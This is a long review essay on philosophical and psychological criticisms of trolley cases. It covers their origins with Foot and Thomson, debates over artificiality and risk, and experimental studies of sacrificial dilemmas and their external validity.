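# Criticisms of trolley cases: artificiality, external validity and method

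## What are trolley cases, and what are they used for?

Trolley cases are invented stories that ask whether one person may be harmed to save more people. The name comes from the best-known case, in which a runaway trolley, or tram, is about to hit five people on the track, though many trolley cases don't involve a trolley. The British philosopher Philippa Foot published the tram story in 1967, and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the "trolley problem" in 1976. Moral philosophers use the cases to test principles about when one person may be harmed for the good of others. Since about 2000, psychologists have also used them in experiments with volunteers. They call them sacrificial dilemmas, meaning short scenarios in which harming one person is the only way to prevent harm to several.

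Critics in both philosophy and psychology object that trolley cases are too artificial to teach anyone much about morality. The objection is hard to make precise because the two fields use the cases for different purposes.

### Three cases and a puzzle

In the Switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead. In the Footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man. The only way to save the five is to push him into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him.

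In the Transplant case, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs: two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come to the clinic for a check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs and he says no. The surgeon could kill him anyway and save the five.

People judge trolley cases differently even when the same numbers of lives are at stake. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, thought that the bystander may turn the trolley, and wrote that everybody to whom she had put the Footbridge and Transplant cases rejected the killing. Surveys show less agreement: *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, cites earlier samples in which about four-fifths of participants approved of throwing the switch and about half approved of pushing the man. The gap between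 the two cases does seem consistent. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas, including Switch and Footbridge, and found the same qualitative pattern in every country, though its strength varied considerably.

Most people accept killing one person to save five at the switch, but far fewer accept it on the bridge or in the clinic. The puzzle is why saving four more lives would justify the killing at the switch but not in the other cases.

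Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, was writing about abortion and gave the tram only a few lines. Her target was the doctrine of double effect, which Catholics invoked to support their views on abortion. It holds that one may sometimes bring about a harm that one merely foresees, even though it would be wrong to aim at the same harm as an end or a means. Foot compared two cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. In the other, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled by the idea of framing the innocent man. The doctrine can explain this difference, because the judge needs the innocent man to die, while the driver does not need the workman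 to die and would be glad if he escaped.

Foot thought the explanation was wrong, and used another case to show it. Five hospital patients will live if the staff manufacture a certain gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. Nobody aims at his death or benefits from it, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot proposed instead that the driver faces two negative duties (duties not to injure), because he will injure somebody whatever he does, and so should do the least injury he can. The judge, who can avoid injuring anyone, would be breaking a negative duty to fulfil a positive one (a duty to bring aid), and negative duties are in general stricter. She gave the same account of killing a man for "spare parts". Hallvard Lillehammer recounts in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem* that this example soon replaced the judge as the standard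 contrast to the driver.

Thomson wanted to show that this answer fails too. Her 1976 article, *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, examined the belief that killing is worse than letting die, which people use to draw conclusions about abortion, euthanasia and scarce medical resources. In her version of Foot's story, the driver has died of shock and a passenger must decide whether to turn the trolley. If the passenger does nothing, he lets five people die but does not kill them. Under Foot's principle, he therefore may not turn the trolley, just as the surgeon may not cut up the young man. But Thomson assumed that anyone who would let the driver turn the trolley would also let the passenger do so.

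In 1985 Thomson replaced the passenger with the bystander at the switch and offered her own solution, which rests on two facts about him. He redirects an existing threat from five people to one, and he does so by means that do not in themselves infringe anyone's rights. Turning a trolley onto another track wrongs nobody if it somehow misses the man there, whereas pushing a man off a bridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. The surgeon does not redirect an existing threat, because his patients are threatened by organ failure and he himself would be the threat to the young man.

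### How a case tests a principle

Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, describe the procedure behind these exchanges. They use the term "fanciful example" for any wholly invented, heavily stipulated case, and they think such examples most often serve as counterexamples. The philosopher starts from a belief that the reader holds or is tempted to hold. She invents a situation in which that belief implies a definite verdict, and she rules out ways of avoiding that verdict. The reader then judges the situation. If the reader's judgement contradicts the verdict, even after some thought, the reader has to revise either the judgement or the belief.

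A reader who approves of turning the trolley might conclude that one may always kill one person to save five. Thomson's Transplant case tests that principle. Her surgeon's transplants always take, so the reader can't object that the operation might fail. The five patients will die today, so they can't wait for another donor. The young man whose organs would save them has refused, so the reader can't assume he consents. The principle implies that the surgeon may kill him for his organs. Almost every reader judges that the surgeon may not, and must then either drop the word "always" from the principle or give up that judgement.

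Transplant does not show that killing one to save five is always wrong, or identify the feature that makes it wrong in this case. Act consequentialists, who think it always right to do what brings about the greater good, can keep that belief and call the judgement about Transplant a mistake. Stoner and Swartwood accept that further argument might show everyone's judgement about a case to be misguided. In the method of reflective equilibrium, philosophers adjust principles and judgements to fit each other, and sometimes they give up the judgement. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes how Thomson decided in 2008 that the bystander may not turn the trolley after all. One of Thomson's arguments gives the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto a track where he himself is standing. If he can save the five by sacrificing himself, she argued, he may not sacrifice the workman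 instead; and since morality does not require him to sacrifice himself, he should let the five die.

Frances Kamm has done more than most to refine the use of trolley cases. She is a nonconsequentialist, which means she thinks the rightness of an act depends on more than how good its results are. She says trolley cases look unrealistic because philosophers build them "like scientific experiments", to separate theories that agree about ordinary conduct. A case is useful when one principle permits an act and a rival principle forbids it.

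Some people suggest that only the "up close and personal" shove makes the act in the Footbridge case wrong. To test this, Kamm keeps the bridge, the man and the five, but replaces the shove with a button that works a mechanical device and topples him. She finds the act just as impermissible and concludes that bodily contact was not the explanation. Foot had reasoned in much the same way about certainty. She knew that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the side track would die. But if the judge's victim is sure to die and the driver's is not, the difference in odds might explain the difference in moral verdicts, so she made the odds the same in both cases.

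The comparison with experiments is limited because an experimenter reads a result off an instrument, while Kamm's result is her own judgement about the case. A reader who does not share that judgement has no measurement to check. The comparison still explains why a philosopher may take "this could never happen" as a sign that a case is well designed.

### The case as a stimulus

Philosophers ask why the bystander may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate. Psychologists use the same cases to study what leads people to think so. *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, separates the two questions and finds no sign that Thomson cared about the psychological one.

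Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, made this use of the cases prominent. They proposed that people judge Footbridge and Switch differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death stirs more emotion than the thought of hitting a switch. To test this, they wrote 60 dilemmas and sorted them into three groups. "Moral-personal" dilemmas involved serious bodily harm to particular people, where the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat (a criterion adapted from Thomson). This group included versions of Footbridge and Transplant. The "moral-impersonal" group included Switch and a story about keeping the money from a lost wallet. The third group contained non-moral dilemmas, such as whether to travel by bus or by train.

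Nine undergraduates in each of two experiments read the dilemmas in a brain scanner and pressed a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas than during the others, and some areas linked to working memory were less active. The researchers also analysed response times in the second experiment. Participants who called a personal violation "appropriate" took longer than those who called it "inappropriate", as if they had to overcome a first reaction. To check whether they were slow merely because their answer was unusual, the researchers had included dilemmas in which most people approve of a personal violation, such as smothering a crying baby whose noise would lead enemy soldiers to a whole group. Participants were slow to approve in these cases too.

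Eighteen students is a small sample, but the change in how the cases are used matters more here. Thomson uses a judgement about Footbridge as a premise in an argument about what is right, whereas Greene and colleagues treated the judgements of people in the scanner as data, regardless of whether they were right. They said explicitly that their conclusion was "descriptive rather than prescriptive", but they hoped it would help to explain judgements about the more complicated dilemmas of public and private life as well as those about footbridges.

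Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted at least 136 papers since 2000 in behavioural science outlets that explicitly discussed trolley problems. Of these, 65 reported original studies that used the problems as experimental material. Psychology textbooks had also begun to include trolley problems in lessons on moral judgement.

### What "artificial" means as an objection

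Critics of the use of trolley cases in philosophy argue that artificial cases yield bad principles. To support this, they must show that the artificiality distorts the judgement about a case or the lesson drawn from it. Pointing out that the events are rare is not enough, because even a rare counterexample can refute a claim about what one may always do. The stipulations may remove things that a sound judgement depends on, such as doubt about the outcome or the chance of finding another way out. Readers may also be unable to imagine the situation as described, and so answer a different question from the one the author asked. Allen Wood, Barbara Fried and Guy Crain have pressed such objections in recent years, but R. M. Hare in 1981 and Edmund Pincoffs in 1986 had already criticised philosophers' use of such cases, before the experiments began.

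Critics of psychologists' use of trolley cases say that the answers do not generalise. The rarity of such cases does matter to this criticism. A researcher who collects opinions about footbridge cases to build a general theory of moral judgement needs some reason to think that people judge other matters in the same way, whether or not those opinions are correct. A moral principle could withstand Wood's and Fried's objections even if the experiments revealed nothing about everyday judgement, and the reverse is also possible.

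Psychologists discuss the problem in terms of external validity, which is how far a study's results hold for other situations, people and times. Bauman and colleagues suspect that trolley experiments have little external validity, and they examine the question through three kinds of realism. Experimental realism is how far a study engages its participants and gets them to take it seriously. Mundane realism is how closely its events resemble those of everyday life. Psychological realism is how far it triggers the same mental processes as the real situations it represents.

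People may become absorbed in a laboratory task that resembles nothing in their lives, and they may be bored by a questionnaire about an ordinary quarrel. Low mundane realism, or a lack of resemblance to everyday life, therefore doesn't invalidate an experiment by itself, though it is what most people have in mind when they call the Footbridge case silly. Bauman and colleagues accept that an experiment can sometimes do without mundane realism. They think it always needs psychological realism, because a study can't test a theory about particular mental processes if it triggers different ones.

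## Do trolley cases leave out what matters in real moral choices?

Allen Wood, an American philosopher best known for his work on Kant, criticised trolley cases in "Humanity as an End in Itself", his commentary in the second volume of Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). Stoner and Swartwood, who defend the cases, cite him as complaining that some cases elicit unreliable judgements and that they look nothing like the decisions people really make. In a real railway yard, one person's job is to work the switch and someone else is responsible for the brakes, whereas the Switch case contains only a bystander and six people on the tracks. Parfit responded to Wood and three other commentators in Part Five of the book, as Chappell notes in *Climbing Which Mountain?* (2012).

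The complaint about unreliable judgements has some force. *Fanciful Examples* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2017) discusses a case by Jeff McMahan in which a woman takes a drug to increase her sexual pleasure, knowing that it will probably cause any child she conceives to be disabled. McMahan expects readers to condemn her. Elizabeth Barnes objected that the case invites common prejudices about mothers, women's pleasure and disabled children, and Stoner and Swartwood agree that nobody should base an argument on it. But true stories provoke prejudice too, and an author who invents a case can at least leave out the details that provoke it. Readers therefore have reason to distrust particular cases, invented or true, but not invented cases as a class.

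The complaint about resemblance is harder to deal with, and later critics have pressed it further.

### High stakes and anonymous agents

Crain (2023), in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy*, first objects that trolley cases concern high-stakes decisions, which most people rarely make, so a method built on them ignores most of moral life, such as whether to phone one's mother or pass on a piece of gossip. Crain also worries that students will conclude that ethics is only about emergencies. Stoner and Swartwood reply that this worry is a reason to teach the method better.

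They reply to the main objection by arguing that extreme cases can correct beliefs about ordinary ones. They use the Monty Hall problem as an analogy. A prize is hidden behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Many people think that switching makes no difference. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens 98 empty ones, it becomes obvious that the contestant should switch, and the same reasoning applies to three doors.

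Their moral example is Peter Unger's story of Bob's Bugatti. Bob has put his retirement savings into an expensive car and parked it just beyond the end of a railway siding. A train is about to hit a child on the main track. Bob can divert it down the siding, which will destroy the car, but he lets the child die. Nearly everyone thinks his choice is monstrous. Unger uses the story to challenge the belief that large sacrifices for strangers are admirable but never required. That belief affects how people plan a monthly budget, so a story about an extraordinary choice can bear on an everyday one.

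But the Monty Hall comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is. Anyone who doubts that the lesson of the hundred-door version applies to three doors can calculate that switching wins two times in three, or play the game a few hundred times. We can't check the inference from Bob's case to a monthly budget in the same way. Bob is the only person who can save the child, he can see the child, and he has to make only one sacrifice. A donor to a charity is one of many, doesn't know whom her money will help, and will get another appeal next month. Unger may be able to show that these differences don't matter, but he needs more than the story to do it.

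Crain's second objection is that when a case identifies the person who has to act only as "a surgeon" or "you", readers of any background tend to imagine someone from a Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic society. The case is then less general than it seems, and people who don't fit that picture are left out of the idea of a moral agent.

Stoner and Swartwood say that their students, including those from other kinds of society, often supply details from their own lives. They also think the argument would survive even if Crain were right. A reader who pictures George Clooney as the surgeon in Transplant still judges that he may not kill the young man, and the counterexample needs only that judgement. To show how little the biography matters, they rewrite the case around Sara, a divorced surgeon of 37 with two children, large student loans and a strained relationship with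 her Muslim parents, and the result reads as parody.

They concede that a case fails if readers supply details that reverse the verdict. That seems unlikely with Transplant, where people widely agree. Footbridge is less secure. The survey samples described earlier split roughly in half over pushing the man, and two teachers' impressions of their classrooms are weak evidence of what readers in general imagine.

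### Is a trolley case like a drug trial?

Crain's third objection is that trolley cases misdescribe moral decision-making. They present a choice as isolated, uninfluenced and fully conscious, with the options already listed. In real life, habit and past experience shape people's decisions, which they make under uncertainty and often without a single moment of choice. Other critics have added that the stipulations leave no room for moral skill. A wise person facing a real situation notices what is important in it and finds an option nobody had listed, but a trolley case specifies what is important in advance and rules out any other option.

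Stoner and Swartwood reply that the cases were never meant to model decisions. They compare them to a randomised trial of a cancer drug. The trial looks nothing like a consultation, in which doctor and patient work out a treatment together, but it would be absurd for a doctor to reject the trial for that reason. Researchers find out whether the drug works, and doctors use the finding alongside everything they know about the patient. Similarly, a philosopher uses an invented case to improve a belief, and people apply the improved belief with whatever skill they have.

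On this account, people misuse an invented case when they treat it as a model of a real decision. The standard example is the ticking bomb, in which torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a bomb and save many lives. Stoner and Swartwood argue that the case, used properly, shows that hardly anyone believes on reflection that torture is wrong in every conceivable situation. It doesn't follow that governments should have torture available, though some people have used the case to argue this. Real investigators seldom know that there is a bomb or that they have the right suspect, and torture doesn't produce reliable testimony.

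Henry Shue, a critic of the ticking-bomb argument, explained how such cases mislead: "Idealization adds sparkle, abstraction removes dirt." Idealization adds helpful features that reality lacks, such as certainty about the prisoner, and abstraction removes real ones that are unhelpful. Shue wrote in 1978 that "artificial cases make bad ethics". By 2005 he had narrowed this to a warning against basing institutional preparations on imaginary cases. Stoner and Swartwood accept the narrower version.

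The drug-trial analogy answers the complaint that trolley cases don't look like real decisions. It gives much less reason to think that a belief refined on trolley cases will work in practice, because nobody can count how often a moral belief turned out to be right. A cancer trial, by contrast, ends with a count of how many patients survived on each treatment. Doctors can then see whether their own patients do as well, and stop using the drug if they don't.

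In their 2017 article, Stoner and Swartwood called the comparison between thought experiments and science loose "at best" and denied that Transplant supplies data. They argued that resolving the conflicts a case exposes among readers' beliefs makes those beliefs more coherent and, with luck, truer. But coherent beliefs may still give bad guidance about a hospital budget. The only way to find out is to apply them to realistic cases and think hard about the results, which is the work critics accuse philosophers of neglecting.

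This matters little when a philosopher only wants to refute a belief, since one good counterexample is enough. It becomes a problem when the philosopher proposes a general lesson to replace that belief.

Stoner and Swartwood give an example of this. James Rachels described two men who each want a young cousin dead for the inheritance. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in to do the same, but sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Stoner and Swartwood reject the inference because a difference that doesn't matter in one setting may matter in another. Foot, for example, described a rescuer who drives past one dying man to reach five others in time, and a second rescuer who reaches them by running over a man trapped in the road. Most people think the second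 rescuer acts worse.

Rachels's stories are no more fanciful than many crime reports, so the mistake isn't limited to trolley cases. But the same caution applies to any principle that philosophers have developed using trolley cases and hope to use elsewhere.

### Fried on risk

Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, argues that principles drawn from trolley cases fail elsewhere. She identifies four features that the cases share. The agent knows for certain what each choice will lead to. The agent is an individual, not an institution. The possible victims are identifiable people nearby. The agent faces the choice only once, so readers never consider what would happen if the same principle governed many such choices.

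According to Fried, almost all the harm that people do to others, crime aside, differs from the harm in trolley cases because it comes from socially useful conduct that carries some risk for people nobody can yet identify. She concludes that if nonconsequentialist principles about harm can't deal with risk, they will have "at best marginal significance". Fried returned to the subject in her book *Facing Up to Scarcity* (2020).

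Fried gives driving as an example in *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions*, Stanford Law School's profile of her work. A careful driver obeying a 55-mile-an-hour limit may still hit a cyclist. Lowering the limit to 45 or even 10 would reduce the risk, but no limit would remove it. Legal philosophers usually answer that drivers need only avoid negligence. When Fried presses them to define negligence, they always offer some form of cost-benefit analysis: drivers should keep the danger to others as low as they can without too great a burden on themselves. She sees this as the utilitarian weighing of one person's loss against another's gain that these philosophers had set out to avoid.

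Lillehammer explains that Fried uses "trolley problem" broadly, to mean any schematic thought experiment in which a few people choose among a few acts with fixed outcomes, so Bob's Bugatti counts as well. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) makes a similar criticism of her second feature in connection with self-driving cars, arguing that it is a mistake to work out what one individual should do at the wheel and then make that the rule for every vehicle.

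Stoner and Swartwood group Fried with Wood and Crain as critics who say the cases are poor models of decisions, but the drug-trial reply doesn't fully answer her. She argues that the principles derived from the cases give no guidance on risk. If she is right, those principles are like a drug that works only on people enrolled in the trial, which would be no use to an oncologist however well the researchers ran the trial.

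Defenders can say that she has found a gap in the cases, which philosophers could fill by writing better ones. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* takes this view, arguing that although standard trolley cases stipulate certainty and leave out legal liability, a thought experiment could in principle include both uncertainty and liability. That is true, and such a case is easy to write, but finding a principle that handles it is harder.

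### Fifty saved, about ten killed

Suppose a germ in the water supply of a region of 10 million people will kill 50 of them this year. The water authority can add a disinfectant that will save all 50 but expose each inhabitant to a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal reaction. The expected number of deaths from the disinfectant is 10. If the risks are independent, the chance that it kills nobody is 0.999999 to the power of 10 million, or about 0.005%, so the authority can be almost certain that it will kill at least one person by adding the disinfectant.

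Saving 50 people when 10 others will die as a result has the same five-to-one ratio as Transplant. The deaths would be a side effect, so the closest of the earlier cases is Foot's hospital, where the staff can save five patients only by making a gas whose fumes will kill a sixth. Someone who thinks it wrong to make the gas may accept a ban on killing one person to save five, even when nobody intends the death, but it isn't clear what this ban implies for the water case.

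If the ban on killing covers any act that is practically certain to kill somebody, the authority must leave the water untreated and let 50 people die to spare about 10. That reading would also rule out most large road-building programmes. If the ban covers only the killing of people whom the agent can identify, it doesn't apply here, because nobody knows who will react badly to the disinfectant. But then it also wouldn't apply to a disinfectant that saved only five people and killed about ten.

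A defender of the ban might instead limit the risk to any one person to, say, one in 100,000. The disinfectant's risk falls well below that limit. It would also do so in a country of 100 million people, where the disinfectant would kill about 100 people to save the same 50.

Now suppose that a blood test identifies exactly ten people who will die if the authority treats the water, and that they cannot be given other water. The authority would be killing ten known people to save 50, which the ban forbids as plainly as it forbids making the gas. Yet the expected numbers of dead and saved are the same as before the test. When a government has to approve a road or a medicine, it doesn't yet know who will die. Whether the ban forbids approval then depends on how one reads it, and none of the readings looks right.

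### Can nonconsequentialists account for risk?

Several nonconsequentialists have tried to do this. In the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue that imposing a risk on someone is itself a kind of harm, and that innocent people have a right against it which other considerations can override. They also extend the doctrine of double effect to probabilities. As Lillehammer summarises their view, direct harmful agency is harder to justify than indirect, other things being equal, whether the harm is certain or only risked. The disinfectant would presumably count as indirect, since a bad reaction wouldn't serve the authority's aims. That would make the risk easier to justify, but it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

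Johann Frick's work on social risk offers a more definite test. One looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows who the victims will be and tries to justify the risk to that person, rather than adding up deaths across the population. Without the disinfectant, an inhabitant with no special information has a five-in-a-million chance of dying from the germ. The disinfectant eliminates the germ but carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction. Everybody's prospects improve, so the authority can justify the treatment to each inhabitant without telling anyone to accept a loss for the sake of others.

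The test also explains why the blood results change the verdict, which looked arbitrary under the ban. Once the ten know who they are, they have nothing to gain from the treatment and will die.

If the justification depends on nobody knowing the names, the authority has an odd incentive never to run the blood test. Some further principle has to determine when officials must find out what they can. The families of the ten people who die may also think it a weak justification that their relatives' prospects were good at the time.

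The test faces more problems when the benefits and the risks fall on different people. Suppose the 50 people live in a neighbouring region, doctors already know who they are, and treating the first region's water is the only way to save them. Each of the 10 million now takes a small risk for no gain. If that entitles each of them to refuse, it rules out the project and also much of ordinary life, such as driving a lorry through a village that gets nothing from the delivery. One could instead compare the strongest individual claims on each side. Certain death outweighs a one-in-a-million risk, so the project may go ahead. But the same comparison would allow the project even if it saved only one of the 50 and caused about ten deaths.

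William FitzPatrick, in the same collection as Nelkin and Rickless, thinks that Thomson was wrong to change her mind about the bystander in the Switch case. He defends turning the trolley by appeal to reasonable norms of shared risk to innocent life in public spaces. People who use streets and railways live with the dangers of both, and may all have reason to accept a norm under which someone turns a runaway vehicle towards fewer of them. If FitzPatrick is right, the Switch case already involves a principle about risk, and Fried has drawn too sharp a line between trolley cases and traffic.

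Much then depends on which norms are reasonable. Fried's question about whether the speed limit should be 55 miles an hour or 45 arises again, and if the only way to answer it is to weigh lives against journey times, "reasonable" will play the same role as "non-negligent" did for the legal philosophers. FitzPatrick's appeal to public spaces also fits some risks better than others. A person who walks beside a tram line has some choice about sharing its dangers, but people in the region with the treated water would have less choice, because they would be exposed through their taps at home.

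## Do sacrificial dilemmas measure ordinary moral judgement?

Psychologists need trolley cases to engage ordinary moral thinking, and Bauman and colleagues doubt that they do. Their argument has three parts, one for each kind of realism (experimental, mundane and psychological), and they ran a small study for each part.

### Laughing at the Footbridge case

Some of the comedy in trolley cases is deliberate. Foot wrote that if the man on the side track escapes, the tram driver "does not then leap off and brain him with a crowbar", and she ended her article by saying that she had not meant the levity to offend. Bauman and colleagues report that students laugh at the Footbridge case in class and enjoy its grisly details, but are noticeably less comfortable discussing child labour, drone strikes or waterboarding.

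To see whether this happens in experiments too, the researchers gave 84 psychology undergraduates either the Switch case or the Footbridge case, then asked whether it was funny, whether it was amusing and whether it made them laugh. Of those who read Footbridge, 63% found at least a little humour in it, compared with 33% of those who read Switch. The amusement was mostly mild, with average scores of 2.1 for Footbridge and 1.0 for Switch on a scale from 0 to 5. The students read no other kind of story, so it is hard to say how much of the amusement is specific to trolley cases.

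Bauman and colleagues give two reasons why amusement might matter. First, people tend to laugh at what humour researchers call benign violations, which are things that look wrong but are harmless, perhaps because they could never happen. A reader who laughs at the man on the bridge probably no longer takes his death seriously. Second, people in a good mood tend to avoid thoughts that would spoil it, so an amused reader may give little thought to the death the researcher wants her to weigh.

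These are reasons to expect amusement to change people's verdicts, but the survey shows only that people are amused. Bauman and colleagues did not report whether the students who laughed at Footbridge judged the push more leniently than those who didn't. The students who read Footbridge, the funnier case, also condemned the act more, rating its wrongness at 3.3, against 1.4 for throwing the switch. If laughter makes killing seem more acceptable, it presumably narrows the well-known gap between the two cases, so it can't be the cause of that gap.

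### Does mirth change the verdict?

A few experimenters have put people in a cheerful mood before giving them a dilemma. Valdesolo and DeSteno, in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (2006), showed 79 people five minutes of either the comedy programme *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a Spanish village. The participants then answered the Switch and Footbridge cases, mixed in with some non-moral questions. Ten of the 41 who watched the comedy called pushing the man "appropriate", compared with three of the 38 who watched the documentary. Large majorities of both groups approved of throwing the switch.

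Valdesolo and DeSteno start from Greene's view that pushing someone stirs more emotion than throwing a switch, and suggest that a good mood from another source weakens the bad feeling. This is plausible, but the difference between the groups would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if one fewer person in the comedy group had approved of the push. There seems to be no direct replication.

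In a related experiment published in 2011, Strohminger and colleagues found that mirth made people more willing to accept violations of moral rules, whereas elevation, the uplifting feeling of watching someone act virtuously, made them less willing, according to Brigaud and Blanc's *When Dark Humor and Moral Judgment Meet in Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2021). Both feelings are pleasant, so a good mood can't be the whole explanation. De la Viña (2015) likewise contrasts the comedy result with a study in which people who had a sweet drink did not judge significantly differently from people who had water. Joking may have its own effect because it makes the situation seem unserious, which is close to what Bauman and colleagues feared.

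Brigaud and Blanc then had 136 female students in Montpellier read six jokes, either dark or harmless, before answering four dilemmas. (In one of the dark jokes, a lawyer asks a coroner why he signed a death certificate without checking for a pulse, and the coroner asks whether anyone has found the head.) Both sets of jokes cheered the students up equally. The kind of joke made no difference in Footbridge and another dilemma where the killing benefits only other people. But in dilemmas where the killer also saves herself, such as throwing someone out of an overloaded lifeboat, the students who had read dark jokes approved of the killing more often. Since everybody read jokes, the experiment can't show how reading jokes compares with reading none.

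In all of these studies, the amusement came from something other than the dilemma, so they test the worry only indirectly. Brigaud and Blanc also had students rate their happiness on a nine-point scale. The average was 5.4 on arrival, 6.1 after the jokes and 4.2 after the dilemmas. The students do not seem to have enjoyed the dilemmas, though this may be partly because the researchers had told them that the situations were serious.

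### Cases nobody expects to face

Bauman and colleagues say that students who don't laugh at the Footbridge case often argue with it. The students doubt whether a man's body could stop a trolley, and ask whether they may ignore the law and why the workmen can't get out of the way. The researchers asked 223 people online to read five scenarios and say how far they agreed with statements such as "It's easy to imagine being in a situation like this". On a seven-point scale of realism, Footbridge scored 3.5 and Switch 3.9.

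The Heinz dilemma scored 4.8. In this story, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg made standard in research on moral reasoning, a man's wife is dying of cancer and a druggist is charging ten times what her medicine cost to make. The man can raise only half the price and has to decide whether to steal the medicine. Two scenarios about contemporary issues scored much higher, with 6.4 for whether a committed gay couple should be able to marry and 6.5 for whether a 19-year-old who can't support herself should be able to have an abortion.

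Bauman and colleagues conclude that psychologists took a step backwards when they replaced the Heinz dilemma with trolley cases. The comparison with the contemporary issues is less telling, because neither contemporary scenario involves sacrificing one life to save a larger number. It shows that believable moral questions are easy to write, but not that believable sacrificial dilemmas are.

When Bauman and colleagues asked 70 psychology students who had not met the cases in courses or earlier studies at their university, 64% already recognised Switch and 39% recognised Footbridge. Such familiarity has weakened one possible defence of strange cases, that people have no rehearsed answers to them.

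The strangeness would do little harm if participants accepted the story as told. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) checked this by asking participants to suspend disbelief and excluding those who said they couldn't or wouldn't. They excluded 31 of 664 people (about 5%) in one experiment and 44 of 410 in another, though some of these were only confused. (Bauman and colleagues give the second figure as 12%, which is 44 as a share of the 366 who remained.) The remaining participants estimated how likely the plan was to work in real life.

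Participants who expected a worse outcome than the one in the story rated the act as less acceptable. So even people who had agreed to accept the story's premises seem to have rated the act lower because they doubted it would work. Greene and colleagues interpret this finding cautiously, since people who dislike an act may decide afterwards that it would have failed.

Disbelief did not account for their main result, however. They wrote four versions of Footbridge in which a bystander called Joe pushes the man with his hands, pushes him with a pole, drops him through a trapdoor using a switch beside him, or works the trapdoor from a distance. After adjusting for the estimates of success, they found that people thought the killing less acceptable with the pole than with the nearby switch. Whether Joe touched the man or stood close to him made no detectable difference. "Personal force" did make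 a difference, meaning that the force acting on the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. FORRT's online atlas of replications has an entry, *Pushing moral buttons*, that lists one replication, by Lynds and Mackinnon in 2024, which partly confirmed the result. Kamm had tried much the same comparison on herself and found pressing the button no more acceptable than shoving the man.

Bauman and colleagues approve of these precautions but note that most researchers who use trolley cases don't take them. They also doubt that statistical adjustment removes the whole problem, and think it would be simpler to write stories people believe.

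### Fruit flies and human bones

The experiment with Joe's pole is the kind of study the psychologist Douglas Mook defended in 1983. As Bauman and colleagues explain his argument, many experimenters want to know whether a theory correctly predicts what people will do under conditions the experimenter has arranged, not how often something happens in ordinary life. If it does, the theory may also apply in settings unlike the laboratory, so on this view it doesn't matter that nobody will ever face the situation on the footbridge with Joe.

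But even Mook required psychological realism. Bauman and colleagues illustrate this with research on fruit flies. Geneticists can learn about people from flies because DNA works basically the same way in both, but nobody would study a fly's exoskeleton to learn about human bones.

They tried to find out which of these the trolley cases resemble by looking at how people react to disagreement. Earlier studies had found that people who hold an opinion as a moral conviction are uncomfortable around those who reject it. Yet in the researchers' classes, nobody shuns the student who would push the man. They asked 48 people online to judge both cases and say how far each answer reflected their core moral values. The participants also rated how comfortable they would be with someone of the opposite opinion in ten roles, including roommate, personal doctor and president of the United States.

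Among people who found the cases unusually realistic, those with stronger convictions felt more discomfort, but conviction and discomfort were not reliably related among people who rated the realism as average or low. Bauman and colleagues infer that people become tolerant of disagreement when they think the situation is unreal, and that the difficulty of the choice alone doesn't have this effect.

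This evidence only weakly supports a large claim. The sample was small, and in the Switch case the difference between high and low realism only just reached statistical significance. The researchers measured realism but did not vary it, so earnest people may be more inclined both to believe a story and to mind when others disagree. Two of the five items on the realism scale also asked whether the case was funny or humorous, so the scale combines two of the complaints that the article tries to separate.

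Discomfort with people who disagree also comes after the verdict. It usually accompanies a moral judgement, but people who don't feel it may still have reached their judgement in the usual way, and Greene's theory is about how people reach moral judgements.

Bauman and colleagues don't want psychologists to abandon sacrificial dilemmas. They see nothing wrong with asking people to weigh one harm against another, and object mainly to the fantastic settings and to relying heavily on a few stories. They suggest adding trade-offs people really face: engineers balance a product's risks against its benefits, hospitals ration scarce treatments, and conservationists sometimes harm one species to protect another. If a finding holds across such different materials, the oddity of the trolley cases can't have produced it.

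### More believable dilemmas

Other researchers have since written more realistic dilemmas. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* (Körner and Deutsch, 2022) includes 38 based on documented events. In one, the head of France's biomedicine agency must decide in 2007 whether to try out a new criterion of death. It would make many more organs available for transplant, but a few patients whom doctors might have revived would die. Another concerns an operation that would kill one conjoined twin to save the other.

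In two studies, one of German speakers and one of Americans, 789 people rated some of these historical cases alongside standard trolley-type dilemmas. The German speakers found the historical cases more typical of real life (5.0 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale) and less absurd (3.2 against 4.7), and spent slightly longer per word on them. The differences were smaller among the Americans, who also found the historical cases easier to take seriously.

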